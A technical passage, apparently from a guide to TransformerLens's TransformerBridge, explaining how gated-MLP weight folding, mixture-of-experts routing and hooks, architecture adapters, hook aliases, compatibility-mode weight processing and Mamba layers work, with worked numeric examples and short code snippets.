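Weight processing that folds in the scale γ of the norm before a gated MLP must fold it into both `W_gate` and `W_in`, because both are applied to the norm's output. A routine written for GPT-2 would change only `W_in`. Take a SiLU-gated MLP with a single input of 1, a γ of 2, a gate weight of 1 and a linear weight of 1.5. The projections are 2 and 3, and the activation is SiLU(2) × 3 = 5.28. If the routine folds γ into only the linear weight and then removes it from the norm, the gate projection falls to 1 and the activation to 0.73 × 3 = 2.19.

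Models that combine a gated MLP with LayerNorm raise a further problem. LayerNorm's bias β adds the constants $\beta W_{gate}$ and $\beta W_{in}$ to the two projections, and each has to be added before the multiplication. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.components*, which documents an early version of HookedTransformer, the gated MLP has no gate bias and adds `b_in` after the multiplication. If the constant for the linear branch is 1, the example neuron's activation should rise to 1.76 × 4 = 7.05, but adding 1 to the product gives 6.28. TransformerBridge's gated class accepts a separate bias for each matrix. Llama, Qwen and Gemma avoid the problem because they use RMSNorm, which has no β.

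## Mixture-of-experts layers

A gated MLP runs all its neurons on every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces that single MLP with many, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. The model can then have far more parameters without a matching increase in computation. DeepSeek V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V3*.

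### From router logits to the layer's output

The router is usually one matrix, $W_r$, with a column for each expert. Given the normalized vector $\hat{x}$ at one position, a typical layer works in five steps:

1. The router computes $\hat{x} W_r$, which gives one logit per expert.
2. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p_e$.
3. The layer selects the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities. Call this set $S$.
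4. It gives each selected expert a weight $w_e$, which is either $p_e$ itself or $p_e$ divided by the total for the selected experts.
5. It runs the selected experts, which are usually gated MLPs, and adds up their weighted outputs:

$$\mathrm{MoE}(\hat{x}) = \sum_{e \in S} w_e\, \mathrm{GatedMLP}_e(\hat{x})$$

Take four experts with router logits of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and let $k$ be 2. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.58, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08, so the layer selects experts 0 and 1. Suppose they return $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. The choice in step 4 then gives two different results:

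| Weights | Expert 0 | Expert 1 | Total | Layer output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities as they are | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.79 | (1.16, 0.85) |
| Renormalized | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1 | (1.46, 1.08) |

Renormalizing the two selected experts' softmax weights gives the same weights as a softmax over their logits alone, which is how the NumPy code in *sparsely gated mixture of experts moe* computes them. A converter can therefore use either method.

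Mixtral always renormalizes the router weights of the selected experts. OLMoE and Qwen's MoE models do so only if the configuration field `norm_topk_prob` is set, so a library has to read the field for each model. According to the TransformerLens commit log, the first HookedTransformer code for OLMoE left this field as a to-do item, and a later commit implemented it.

Making the wrong choice about renormalization scales the layer's output by the wrong factor but leaves its direction unchanged. The selected probabilities add up to at least $k$ divided by the number of experts, and at most 1. OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts, so if the router gives all 64 nearly equal probabilities, renormalizing by mistake makes the output almost eight times too large. If the selected probabilities already add up to nearly 1, the same mistake has almost no effect. The factor differs from token to token, so no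 constant can correct it. The next norm doesn't remove the error either, because the layer adds its output to a stream that already contains other vectors.

### Neurons that exist only for some tokens

HookedTransformer puts the router and experts in the block's MLP slot. `mlp.hook_expert_indices` holds the indices of the selected experts, and `mlp.hook_expert_weights` holds the router's weights. If the weights have one entry for every expert, they come from the softmax over all experts, and a researcher has to take the selected experts' entries and renormalize them to get the weights the layer applies.

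`hook_mlp_out` keeps its usual meaning and shape. It holds the weighted sum of the experts' outputs, one vector per position, so splitting the residual stream into each layer's contribution works as it does for Llama.

Single neurons are harder to compare. In Llama, "neuron 500 of layer 10" identifies one neuron. In Mixtral, it matches eight unrelated neurons, one in each of the layer's experts, so the researcher must add an expert number. A neuron's activation also exists only for tokens that the router sends to its expert. In HookedTransformer, each expert has its own hooks, such as `blocks.10.mlp.experts.3.hook_post`. The first axis of the tensor at this hook runs over the tokens that reached expert 3, with no separate batch and position axes.

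This breaks activation patching, sometimes without raising an error. Suppose the router sends positions 2 and 5 to expert 3 in one prompt, and positions 2 and 6 in another. Expert 3's activation tensors both have two rows, so copying the first into the second runs, but it puts position 5's activations into position 6. If the numbers of rows differ, the script crashes.

A neuron's average activation depends on how the researcher treats tokens that weren't routed to its expert. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tokens reach an expert, and one of its neurons has an average activation of 2 on them. Counting the other 900 as zero lowers the average to 0.2. But the neuron's activations on those 900 tokens weren't measured, and it might have responded strongly to some of them.

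The layer multiplies each expert's output by that expert's weight, so a neuron's activation alone doesn't show how much it writes to the residual stream. A neuron with an activation of 5.28 adds 3.86 times its writing direction if its expert has a weight of 0.73, and 1.42 times if the weight is 0.27. Code that computes contributions by multiplying `hook_post` by `W_out` also needs to multiply by the expert's weight.

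DeepSeek V3 stores far more neurons than it uses on any one token. The default settings in Modular's *max.pipelines.architectures.deepseekV3* give each MoE layer 256 selectable experts with 2,048 neurons each, or 524,288 in total, plus a shared expert with another 2,048 that is always active. Each token uses eight selected experts and the shared one, so 9 × 2,048 = 18,432 neurons are active per MoE layer, the same number as in each ordinary MLP in the model's first three layers.

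Having so many small experts may make the neurons easier to interpret. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared experts with ordinary MLPs by testing how well a handful of neurons could detect a given property. Neurons in experts were consistently less likely to respond to several unrelated things, and the gap grew as models used a smaller share of their experts. They then treated the whole expert as the unit of analysis and automatically generated descriptions for hundreds of experts. This kind of analysis depends more on which experts the router chooses than on the activations inside each expert.

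A researcher can remove an expert in two ways to study what it does. Setting expert 0's output to zero in the example leaves expert 1 with its weight of 0.27. Setting expert 0's logit to minus infinity before the selection brings in expert 2 instead, and the renormalized weights become 0.62 for expert 1 and 0.38 for expert 2. The result of the second method also depends on how well another expert can replace the missing one.

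### When two experts nearly tie

TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns of larger errors in MoE models than in others. In tests on Mixtral in half precision (16 bits per number), the absolute error of the logits relative to the original model had a standard deviation of about 0.002. The errors are larger because the selection in step 3 can turn a tiny difference into a large one.

If the router logits in the example were instead 2, 1, 0.999 and 0, and expert 2 returned $(0, -4)$ for this token, the original model would select experts 0 and 1 and return $(1.46, 1.08)$. If rounding in an earlier layer then changed the middle logits to 0.999 and 1, the router would select experts 0 and 2. The weights would still be 0.73 and 0.27, but the output would be $(1.46, -1.08)$. A change of 0.001 in each of two logits would move the output by 2.15. An ordinary MLP has no such jump, because its output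 changes continuously with its input.

Rounding errors of this size are normal in 16-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 0.999 and 1 both round to 1, so the selection depends on how the sorting code breaks ties.

Only a tie at the boundary of the selection causes a jump. If two selected experts swap ranks, the layer still runs both and their sum is the same. The size of a jump is the weight at the boundary times the difference between the tied experts' outputs. With eight active experts, that weight is at most 1/8 after renormalization, so jumps tend to be smaller than in Mixtral. But a model with 256 experts has many more candidates near the boundary. One swap can also cause others in later layers, because their routers receive the changed stream.

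The reported standard deviation does not show how the errors are spread over tokens. If one logit in 10,000 were wrong by 0.2 and all the others were exact, the standard deviation would also be 0.002. Such an error would barely affect an experiment that averages over many prompts, but it could change the result of one that depends on a single token.

As a remedy, TransformerLens recommends either loading the model at higher precision or skipping weight processing. Users can skip processing with `from_pretrained_no_processing` in HookedTransformer or by leaving compatibility mode off in TransformerBridge.

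Numerical precision should affect Mixtral's routing in HookedTransformer more than weight processing does. The loader already skips norm folding and the centering of writing weights for this model, and centering the unembedding can't change which experts run because it comes after the last router. A 32-bit model can represent differences of about 10⁻⁷ between router logits near 1, which makes accidental expert swaps far rarer, but it uses twice the memory of a 16-bit one. Comparing its routing with the original model's only makes sense if the original also runs at 32 bits.

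Near-ties also affect interventions, because any edit to an early layer can change which experts later layers select. The edit's effect may then jump where it would change smoothly in an ordinary model. Attribution patching misses these jumps because gradients pass through the weights of the selected experts but not through the selection. In the example, a gradient estimate for the change of 0.001 would be tiny.

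### Shared experts and sigmoid routers

Later models keep the overall scheme but change the experts, the router or both.

| Model | Routed experts | Selected per token | Shared expert | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | No | Softmax |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | No | Softmax |
| Qwen3-MoE (30B) | 128 | 8 | No | Softmax |
| Qwen3.5-MoE | 256 | 8 | Yes | Softmax |
| DeepSeek V3 | 256 | 8 | Yes | Sigmoid, with a correction bias |

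The layer adds a shared expert's output to the weighted sum. The shared expert's neurons have an activation at every position, so they behave like those of an ordinary MLP. `hook_mlp_out` holds the combined output, so a researcher studying the router's effect has to subtract the shared expert's output.

The router in DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax-M2 replaces the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each expert separately. It also uses different numbers for selecting experts and for weighting them. Let $\ell_e$ be the router logit of expert $e$ and $b_e$ its correction bias. DeepSeek V3 computes

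$$s_e = \sigma(\ell_e), \qquad w_e = 2.5\, \frac{s_e}{\sum_{m \in S} s_m}$$

where $S$ contains the experts with the highest values of $s_e + b_e$. The bias therefore affects which experts run but doesn't enter their weights.

With the earlier logits of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, the scores are 0.88, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.50. If expert 2 has a bias of 0.15 and the others have none, its total rises to 0.77, and the layer selects experts 0 and 2. Their weights come from the unbiased scores, 0.88 and 0.62, which gives 0.59 and 0.41 before the factor of 2.5. A reimplementation that computed the weights from the biased scores would produce 0.53 and 0.47.

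The bias spreads the work evenly over the experts. Mixtral-style training instead balances the load with an extra loss term, as the Kempner Institute's *Routers* explains. Under DeepSeek's rule, which MaxText also implements, the training code raises the bias of experts that receive too few tokens. The suggested step size in OLMo-core is on the order of 0.0001. After training, the biases stay in the model as constants.

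This means researchers can't determine which experts ran from the router's logits alone. A selected expert need not have had one of the highest scores, and it may have been selected partly because it was rarely used during training. DeepSeek V3 also restricts selection by group. Modular lists 8 groups of experts, of which 4 are eligible for any one token, so an expert with a high score can be excluded because the rest of its group scored low.

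An intervention that adds the same constant to every router logit has no effect with a softmax, but with a sigmoid it brings large scores closer together. This can change the experts' weights and, through the bias, which experts are selected.

Some models mix MoE layers with ordinary ones. DeepSeek V3 has an ordinary gated MLP in the first 3 of its 61 layers, and GLM-4.7-Flash has a configuration field that gives the type of each layer. A script that looks for a router in every layer stops at the first ordinary one.

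### What TransformerBridge leaves to Hugging Face

A reimplementation has to reproduce each of these routing rules, and a mistake in any of them doesn't change any tensor shapes. TransformerBridge avoids this by wrapping the whole layer in a class called MoEBridge and letting Hugging Face's code do the routing and run the experts. The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/supported_architectures/mixtral.py* (2026) maps only the router separately in Mixtral's layer. MiniMax-M2's router is a custom module, and its adapter delegates the entire MoE block, according to the TransformerLens commit log.

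Several familiar hook names remain, but they refer to different things:

| Hook point | In Llama | In Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| mlp.hook_in | Input to the MLP | Input to the MoE layer |
| mlp.gate.hook_out | Gate projection of each neuron | Output of the router |
| mlp.hook_pre | Gate projection of each neuron | Input to the MoE layer |
| mlp.hook_post | Activation of each neuron | Output of the MoE layer |
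| hook_mlp_out | What the MLP adds to the stream | What the MoE layer adds to the stream |

The entries for `hook_pre` and `hook_post` follow from the aliases in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.moe module*. A script that takes index 500 of `mlp.hook_post` gets a neuron in Llama, but in Mixtral it gets coordinate 500 of the layer's output. Both models are wide enough for the index to work, so no error appears. The size of the last axis distinguishes the two cases, since it is d_model for Mixtral's `hook_post` and would be d_mlp for a hook on neurons. The word "gate" is also ambiguous, because Hugging Face uses it for the router and the adapter keeps that name.

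MoEBridge also has a hook for router scores, which works when the Hugging Face layer returns them with its output. The experts have already run by then, so editing the scores at that hook can't change the layer's output.

Replacing the router's input at `mlp.gate.hook_in` can change which experts are selected and their routing weights. The experts still process the original vector because Hugging Face's code passes it to the router and the experts separately. The reverse experiment holds the routing fixed and changes only the experts' input. Together, these experiments can show whether an earlier layer affects an MoE layer by changing which experts are chosen or by changing their input. This distinction doesn't apply to an ordinary MLP, which has no router.

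Wrapping the layer also has limits. According to TransformerLens, MoEBridge can't handle an ordinary MLP in the same slot, so the Qwen3-MoE adapter supports only models in which every layer has experts. The GLM-4.7-Flash adapter instead treats the router and the shared expert as optional parts that some layers lack.

### Batched experts in Transformers version 5

MoE models used to store each expert as a module of its own. A researcher could attach a PyTorch hook to expert 3 and read its input and output. Version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers packs all the experts of a layer into two large tensors. VeOmni's *Transformers v5 MoE Weight Loading* gives the shapes for Qwen3-MoE, where $E$ is the number of experts:

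| | One expert in the checkpoint | All experts in version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate projection | d_mlp, d_model | First half of gate_up_proj |
| Linear projection | d_mlp, d_model | Second half of gate_up_proj |
| gate_up_proj | none | E, 2 × d_mlp, d_model |
| down_proj | d_model, d_mlp | E, d_model, d_mlp |

The downloaded files still hold separate matrices, which the library merges during loading. For Mixtral, Hugging Face's *Mixture of Experts (MoEs) in Transformers* shows a converter that stacks the experts' `w1` and `w3` matrices and then joins the two stacks into `gate_up_proj`.

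The new layout lets fast GPU routines process many experts at once. Hugging Face's *Experts backends* describes several of these routines. `grouped_mm` sorts the tokens by expert and multiplies them by their experts' weights in one grouped operation. `batched_mm` copies the selected experts' weights for each token, which is faster for small inputs but takes more memory. `sonicmoe` fuses the whole calculation, from routing tokens to projecting them back, so the neurons' activations may never exist as ordinary tensors.

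An "eager" option loops over the selected experts one at a time, but it doesn't restore the old hooks because the loop only slices the large tensors inside a function, and no expert has its own module. Eager attention, by contrast, makes the attention pattern available because Hugging Face's function returns it. PyTorch can still hook the module that holds all the experts. According to vLLM, that module receives the hidden states, the indices of the selected experts and their routing weights. Its output already combines the experts' outputs.

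A researcher can still recompute one expert's activations from the layer's input. If `experts` is the module with Mixtral's batched tensors for layer 10, these lines do so for expert 3:

```python
W_gate, W_in = experts.gate_up_proj[3].T.chunk(2, dim=1)
x = cache["blocks.10.mlp.hook_in"][0]
acts = torch.nn.functional.silu(x @ W_gate) * (x @ W_in)
```

The result has a row for every token, including those the router sent to other experts. The rows for those tokens show what this expert would have computed, so researchers studying the model's actual behavior have to drop them. How to slice the expert weights also depends on the model family. vLLM, for example, checks whether a model stores its expert weights in transposed form before using them.

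Changing an activation takes more work than reading it, since no hook point holds it. To silence neuron 500 of expert 3 for every token, a researcher can edit the weights:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    experts.down_proj[3, :, 500] = 0
```

An edit at one token only requires recomputing the expert's output, multiplying the change by the router's weight for that token, and adding the result at `mlp.hook_out`. HookedTransformer keeps the experts separate, which makes both edits simple, but TransformerLens has deprecated that class and plans to remove it in the next major version.

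The choice of backend can also affect routing. Hugging Face notes that on a GPU, a model set to `grouped_mm` automatically switches to `batched_mm` when it starts generating text. The two sum the same products in different ways, so their rounding errors can differ. A token whose router scores are nearly tied may therefore go to one expert when the model reads it in a prompt and to another when it generates it. Calling `set_experts_implementation("eager")` keeps the same method throughout.

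## Architecture adapters over Hugging Face code

When announcing version 3.0 on April 17, 2026, Larson called adding new models the biggest problem with versions 1 and 2, because HookedTransformer needed a rewritten forward pass for each architecture. Support fell behind the models researchers wanted to study, and model requests piled up. A proposal for the new system on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, also cites the work of verifying each rewritten model. One goal of the proposal was to let researchers load any PyTorch model, including models in closed environments that don't use Hugging Face.

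Version 3 uses Hugging Face's code for most of the forward pass. Each architecture has an adapter, a Python class that maps each part of the canonical form to a Hugging Face module.

At its 2.0 release in 2024, TransformerLens supported about two dozen model families. Version 3.0 launched with 48 architectures and 9,000 models. TransformerLens' *AGENTS.md*, the project's instructions for AI coding agents, put the totals at more than 9,000 models and more than 50 families in September 2026. One adapter serves every model with the same architecture, so at launch there were almost 200 models for each adapter. Support doesn't mean that anyone has tested a particular model. The function `check_model_support` therefore returns two separate answers:

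```python
info = check_model_support("openai-community/gpt2")
info["is_supported"], info["verified"]
```

### From a model's name to a bridge

A user loads a model with `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers`, followed by the model's name on Hugging Face. The reference for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.sources.transformers module* and the bridge's source code show what happens next:

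1. The loader reads the Hugging Face configuration and finds the architecture's name, such as `LlamaForCausalLM`.
2. It copies the settings to their canonical names. Models that process both images and text keep the language model's sizes in a nested configuration, and the loader looks there first.
3. It selects the adapter registered under the architecture's name.
4. Hugging Face's code loads the weights, by default in 32-bit precision and with eager attention.
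5. The bridge finds the Hugging Face module for each canonical component and wraps it.
6. It collects all the hook points in a registry and adds the old HookedTransformer names as aliases.

The adapter has to exist before the weights load because it can include a method, `prepare_loading`, that changes Hugging Face's classes first.

In outline, a wrapper around a simple module such as a linear layer works like this:

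```python
def forward(self, x):
    x = self.hook_in(x)
    x = self.original_component(x)
    return self.hook_out(x)
```

Without any attached functions, the two hooks return their input unchanged, so the result matches Hugging Face's. Some activations also need reshaping. Hugging Face's code joins the heads' outputs into one vector, while scripts written for HookedTransformer need a separate axis for heads at `hook_z`. According to the TransformerLens source code, the bridge sets up this conversion whenever it loads a model. The function that silences head 7 therefore works on both systems.

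### The Llama adapter

An adapter contains settings, a component mapping and rules for reshaping weights. For Llama, the main settings are:

```python
self.cfg.normalization_type = "RMS"
self.cfg.positional_embedding_type = "rotary"
self.cfg.final_rms = True
self.cfg.gated_mlp = True
self.cfg.eps_attr = "variance_epsilon"
```

In HookedTransformer, settings like the first four determine which code runs. Here Hugging Face's model already has the right norms and MLPs, so the settings mainly describe the model for the wrappers and the weight processing. The last line gives the name Llama's norm uses for the small constant ε. Models that otherwise look identical use other names, such as `rms_norm_eps`, and TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* lists using the wrong name as a common mistake. The adapter also copies the number of key-value heads if the configuration has one.

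The component mapping is a nested dictionary. Each entry pairs a canonical name with a wrapper class and a Hugging Face module. This is a shortened version of the entry for attention:

```python
"attn": PositionEmbeddingsAttentionBridge(
    name="self_attn",
    requires_position_embeddings=True,
    submodules={"q": LinearBridge(name="q_proj")},  # also k, v and o
)
```

The wrapper class determines which hook points exist and how they behave. `requires_position_embeddings` indicates that Llama's attention module needs a table of sines and cosines with every call.

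The adapter finds a module by joining the names along a path. For `blocks.5.attn.q`, it takes `model.layers` from the entry for blocks, then appends the index 5, `self_attn` and `q_proj` to get `model.layers.5.self_attn.q_proj`. For the weight `blocks.5.attn.W_Q`, it appends `.weight` to the same module path.

The third part of the adapter converts weights to the canonical shapes. Most adapters call a helper function that supplies four standard rules, shown in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py* (2026). For Llama 3 8B they have these effects:

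| Weight | Rule | Shape before | Shape after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | `(n h) m -> n m h`, n = 32 | 4096, 4096 | 32, 4096, 128 |
| Key and value | `(n h) m -> n m h`, n = 8 | 1024, 4096 | 8, 4096, 128 |
| Output | `m (n h) -> n h m`, n = 32 | 4096, 4096 | 32, 128, 4096 |

If the adapter's author forgets to set the number of key-value heads, the helper uses 32 for the keys too. The rule then splits the 1,024 rows into 32 heads of 32 dimensions without raising an error. The error appears later, when other code requires 128 dimensions per head, and its message may not refer to the missing setting.

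These rules don't affect an ordinary run, because Hugging Face's modules keep their weights in the original layout. Weight processing needs the rules because its formulas work on one head at a time.

New adapters can be short. The one for SmolLM3, a small model family from Hugging Face, has 41 statements and is nearly a copy of Qwen2's, according to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/supported_architectures/smollm3.py* (2026). A HookedTransformer conversion function is about as long. But SmolLM3 omits rotary embeddings in some layers, which HookedTransformer can't do, so supporting SmolLM3 in HookedTransformer would also require changing the shared attention class.

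### What changes for GPT-2

GPT-2's adapter sets the norm to "LN" and the position encoding to "standard", and switches off the options for a gated MLP and a final RMSNorm. Several entries in the component mapping also use different wrapper classes:

| Component | Llama | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | RotaryEmbeddingBridge | PosEmbedBridge |
| Norms | RMSNormalizationBridge | NormalizationBridge |
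| Attention | PositionEmbeddingsAttentionBridge | JointQKVAttentionBridge |
| Attention projections | q, k, v, o | qkv, o |
| MLP | GatedMLPBridge | MLPBridge |
| MLP projections | gate, in, out | in, out |

The four standard weight rules don't fit GPT-2's fused `c_attn` matrix, so the adapter uses a conversion that splits the matrix and then separates the heads. The attention wrapper also gives access to the fused output. In the smallest GPT-2, `blocks.5.attn.qkv.hook_out` holds 2,304 numbers per token, while `blocks.5.attn.q.hook_out` holds only the queries, as 12 heads of 64 numbers each.

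Some adapters also have to repair a model after loading it. Apple's OpenELM keeps its rotation speeds and causal mask outside the weight file, and under version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers both load as zeros. The zero speeds leave queries and keys unrotated, and the empty mask lets tokens attend to later ones. The adapter's `prepare_model` method recomputes the correct values. Baichuan 2's chat models normalize each row of the unembedding matrix during every forward pass. Their adapter normalizes the rows once, so that a script that reads the matrix gets the weights the model uses.

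### What the bridge still computes itself

Larson describes the bridge as applying hooks to the real Hugging Face model. This is only partly true of attention. Hugging Face's attention module returns the pattern after the softmax but not the scores before it, so wrapping the module can't provide `hook_attn_scores`. For rotary models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the bridge therefore replaces the module's forward pass with its own:

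1. It calls Hugging Face's `q_proj`, `k_proj` and `v_proj`, and passes the results through the query, key and value hooks.
2. It normalizes the queries and keys, if the model does so.
3. It rotates them, using sines and cosines from Hugging Face's rotary module, and passes them through `hook_rot_q` and `hook_rot_k`.
4. It computes the scores, including any softcap and mask, and passes them through `hook_attn_scores`.
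5. It applies the softmax and passes the result through `hook_pattern`.
6. It averages the values and calls Hugging Face's `o_proj`.

Most of the remaining computation stays with Hugging Face, but the division depends on the model:

| Part | Who computes it |
|---|---|
| Embedding and unembedding | Hugging Face |
| Order of layers and additions to the residual stream | Hugging Face |
| Sines and cosines for rotation | Hugging Face |
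| Rotation, attention scores, pattern and averaging | The bridge, in Llama and similar models |
| Sliding-window masks in OLMo 3 | Hugging Face builds them and the bridge applies them |
| Llama's MLP | Hugging Face, unless the user turns on weight processing |
| Phi-3's fused MLP | The bridge |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | Hugging Face |
| OpenELM's attention | Hugging Face |

For OpenELM, in the last row, the bridge delegates fully to Hugging Face's code, which handles the different number of heads in each layer. But this leaves no separate hooks for queries, keys and values. A researcher can study what goes into the attention layer and what comes out, but can't patch one head's query.

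Where the bridge does the computation itself, the same kinds of errors can occur as in HookedTransformer. The adapter guide warns developers to check the order of operations and the precision of the softmax, since Hugging Face's code often converts scores to 32 bits for that step. The rotation can also be wrong even with Hugging Face's sines and cosines, because models arrange these values differently. Cohere's models list each value twice in a row, while Llama's repeat the whole list, so the code that applies them has to pair the coordinates to match.

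Even code that remains with Hugging Face may differ from the original. Some OLMo models limit every entry of the queries, keys and values to a fixed range, set by `clip_qkv` in the configuration. Hugging Face's code overwrites the tensors in place to do this, which conflicts with PyTorch's hooks for gradients. The adapter therefore turns the limit off. TransformerLens's developers expect little effect, because limits are typically 100 or more and rarely matter. If a limit is 100 and one entry of a query is 130, though, the original model uses 100 and the bridge uses 130. A researcher can restore the limit with a function attached to the query, key and value hooks:

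```python
limit = bridge.original_model.config.clip_qkv

def clip(x, hook):
    return x.clamp(-limit, limit)
```

Other patches affect more than the model that needs them. Version 5 of Transformers removed some methods that older model code relies on, and TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.model_bridge.compat` module adds them back to Hugging Face's classes. The change lasts for the whole Python session, so an error in the patch could affect a model that the user loads later for an unrelated purpose.

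### New hook names and old aliases

Every wrapper has a `hook_in` and a `hook_out`, so most of the new names are a component's path followed by one of these two words. The exceptions are names for activations inside a component, such as `hook_pattern`. The table lists the main equivalents for block 5 of Llama.

| Old name | New name | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| hook_resid_pre | hook_in | Stream entering the block |
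| attn.hook_q | attn.q.hook_out | Queries |
| hook_attn_out | attn.hook_out | What attention adds |
| hook_resid_mid | ln2.hook_in | Stream after attention |
| hook_mlp_out | mlp.hook_out | What the MLP adds |
| hook_resid_post | hook_out | Stream leaving the block |

The new convention, which Larson calls uniform, standardizes how hook names are built, but the list of names still varies with the architecture. GPT-2 and Llama, for example, differ in their attention and MLP hooks: of the two, only GPT-2 has `attn.qkv.hook_out` and only Llama has `mlp.gate.hook_out`. A script for several families should therefore check that a hook exists before using it.

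The old names still work as aliases, and Larson expects to keep them throughout version 3. They may be removed in version 4.

TransformerLens' page on the bridge's structure mistakenly gives `attn.hook_out` as the new name for both `hook_attn_out` and `hook_resid_mid`. In the block class reference, `hook_resid_mid` correctly points to `ln2.hook_in`, so the two old names return different tensors. Anyone who followed the page to update a script that uses `hook_resid_mid` would get only the attention output instead of the residual stream after attention.

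A short test on GPT-2 or Llama confirms which tensor an installed version returns:

```python
pre = cache["blocks.5.hook_resid_pre"]
attn = cache["blocks.5.hook_attn_out"]
mid = cache["blocks.5.hook_resid_mid"]
print((mid - pre - attn).abs().max())
```

If the aliases are correct, the result is only rounding error. If `hook_resid_mid` returned the attention output, the result would be as large as the largest entry of the stream entering the block.

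Some aliases lead to different kinds of activation in different models. For `hook_pos_embed`, the bridge first looks for `pos_embed.hook_out` and then for `rotary_emb.hook_out`. In GPT-2 this gives the position vectors that the model adds to the token embeddings, but in Llama it leads to the module that produces sines and cosines, which never enter the residual stream. Code that adds `hook_embed` and `hook_pos_embed` to get the initial stream is therefore valid for GPT-2 but not for Llama.

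In models that use AltUp, such as Google's Gemma 3n, the old name `hook_resid_pre` and its usual replacement, `hook_in`, refer to different tensors. AltUp keeps several residual streams side by side and treats one of them as active. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.altup_block module*, `hook_in` returns the whole stack and `hook_resid_pre` returns the active stream. The stack has an extra axis at the front, so `x[:, -1]`, which selects the last token of each prompt in Llama, would select the last prompt in each stream.

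### Opting in to weight processing

HookedTransformer folds norms and centers weights by default, whereas the bridge keeps Hugging Face's weights as they are. The migration guide from TransformerLens calls this the biggest change in behavior. A user who wants the old defaults adds one line after loading the model:

```python
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()
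```

Without the second line, an old script can run but give different numbers. For example, direct logit attribution multiplies a component's output by a column of the unembedding matrix to estimate its effect on one token's logit. Suppose the output is $(1, 1)$, the column is $(3, 4)$, and the final norm has a scale γ of $(2, 0.5)$. If we ignore the norm's divisor, the effect is $2 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 4 = 8$. Processed weights already include γ, so the column is $(6, 2)$ and the script computes 8. With raw weights, it computes 7 unless it applies γ itself.

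Each processing step has its own switch. `no_processing=True` turns off all the steps but keeps compatibility mode's other changes, such as moving some hooks. For example, `hook_mlp_in` in HookedTransformer holds the residual stream before the norm. The bridge maps that name to `mlp.hook_in` by default, which comes after the norm in Llama. Compatibility mode moves the hook to the earlier position, but the user must also turn the hook on with `bridge.set_use_hook_mlp_in(True)`.

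TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* advises against using compatibility mode to compare logits with Hugging Face's, on the grounds that folding changes the weights. However, only centering the unembedding shifts the logits by more than rounding error. A researcher who wants both folded norms and Hugging Face's logits can turn off that step alone with `enable_compatibility_mode(center_unembed=False)`.

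The same page says that the old hook names work only after this call, but in the source code the bridge registers the aliases when it first wraps the model and again after processing. A user can check an installed version by testing, before turning the mode on, whether `"blocks.0.hook_resid_pre"` is in `bridge.hook_dict`.

Processing overwrites the bridge's weights, and restoring them requires reloading the model. Comparing the raw and processed models side by side therefore takes two copies in memory, about 64 GB for Llama 3 8B at 32-bit precision. TransformerLens also warns users not to call the processing function twice.

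### Loading options that disappeared and returned

Version 3.0 launched without four of HookedTransformer's loading options. By June 2026, the source code included two of them again, but the migration guide still listed all four as missing.

| Option | Purpose | In June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| n_devices | Split the model across several GPUs | Available |
| n_ctx | Change the maximum prompt length | Available |
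| first_n_layers | Load only the first layers | Missing |
| move_to_device | Choose whether to move the model after loading | Missing |

The bridge relies on Hugging Face to split a model across GPUs. It converts `n_devices=2` into a memory limit for each of two GPUs, and Hugging Face's code decides which layers go on each. A user can also assign modules to particular GPUs with `device_map`. A user may still be able to load only the first layers with `hf_config_overrides`, which edits the configuration before Hugging Face builds the model. For Llama, setting `num_hidden_layers` to 4 should produce a model with the first four layers.

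The bridge can also wrap models that the user has already loaded, including quantized ones that HookedTransformer rejects. For experiments on small models trained from scratch, `boot_native` builds a randomly initialized model from TransformerLens's own code, without using Hugging Face.

### Layers without attention

Mamba models are state-space models, which carry a fixed-size state from token to token instead of attending to stored keys and values. They have no attention layers or position embeddings. TransformerLens supports Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 through adapters with their own kind of block. Larson described the versions in 3.0 as rough proofs of concept. The adapters provide hooks on Mamba's projections, such as `in_proj` and `out_proj`, but none for queries, keys or an attention pattern. They have separate tests because the standard verification tool is designed for transformers and skips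 them.

Mamba-2 does have a counterpart to the attention pattern. In simplified form, one channel of a layer updates a state $h$ and reads an output $y$ from it:

$$h_i = a_i h_{i-1} + b_i x_i, \qquad y_i = c_i \cdot h_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the input at position $i$, $a_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes the state fade, and $b_i$ and $c_i$ are vectors that the layer computes from the token. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly gives

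$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} (c_i \cdot b_j) \left( \prod_{m=j+1}^{i} a_m \right) x_j$$

The coefficient of $x_j$ shows how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. The vectors $c_i$ and $b_j$ have roles similar to those of a query and a key. If $c_i \cdot b_j$ is always 1 and $a$ is always 0.5, the current token has a weight of 1, the previous token 0.5, and the one before that 0.25.

According to the TransformerLens README, `compute_effective_attention` builds this matrix for Mamba-2. The weights don't pass through a softmax, so they can be negative and needn't add up to one. The function computes the matrix separately from the forward pass, so editing the matrix has no effect on the model. Interventions have to use the hooks on the projections instead.

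Hybrid models combine both kinds of layer. IBM's hybrid Granite models have Mamba-2 layers and attention layers, while Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Next mix ordinary and linear attention. A script that reads an attention pattern in every block will fail on the first block without one. This line selects the blocks of a bridge that have ordinary attention:

```python
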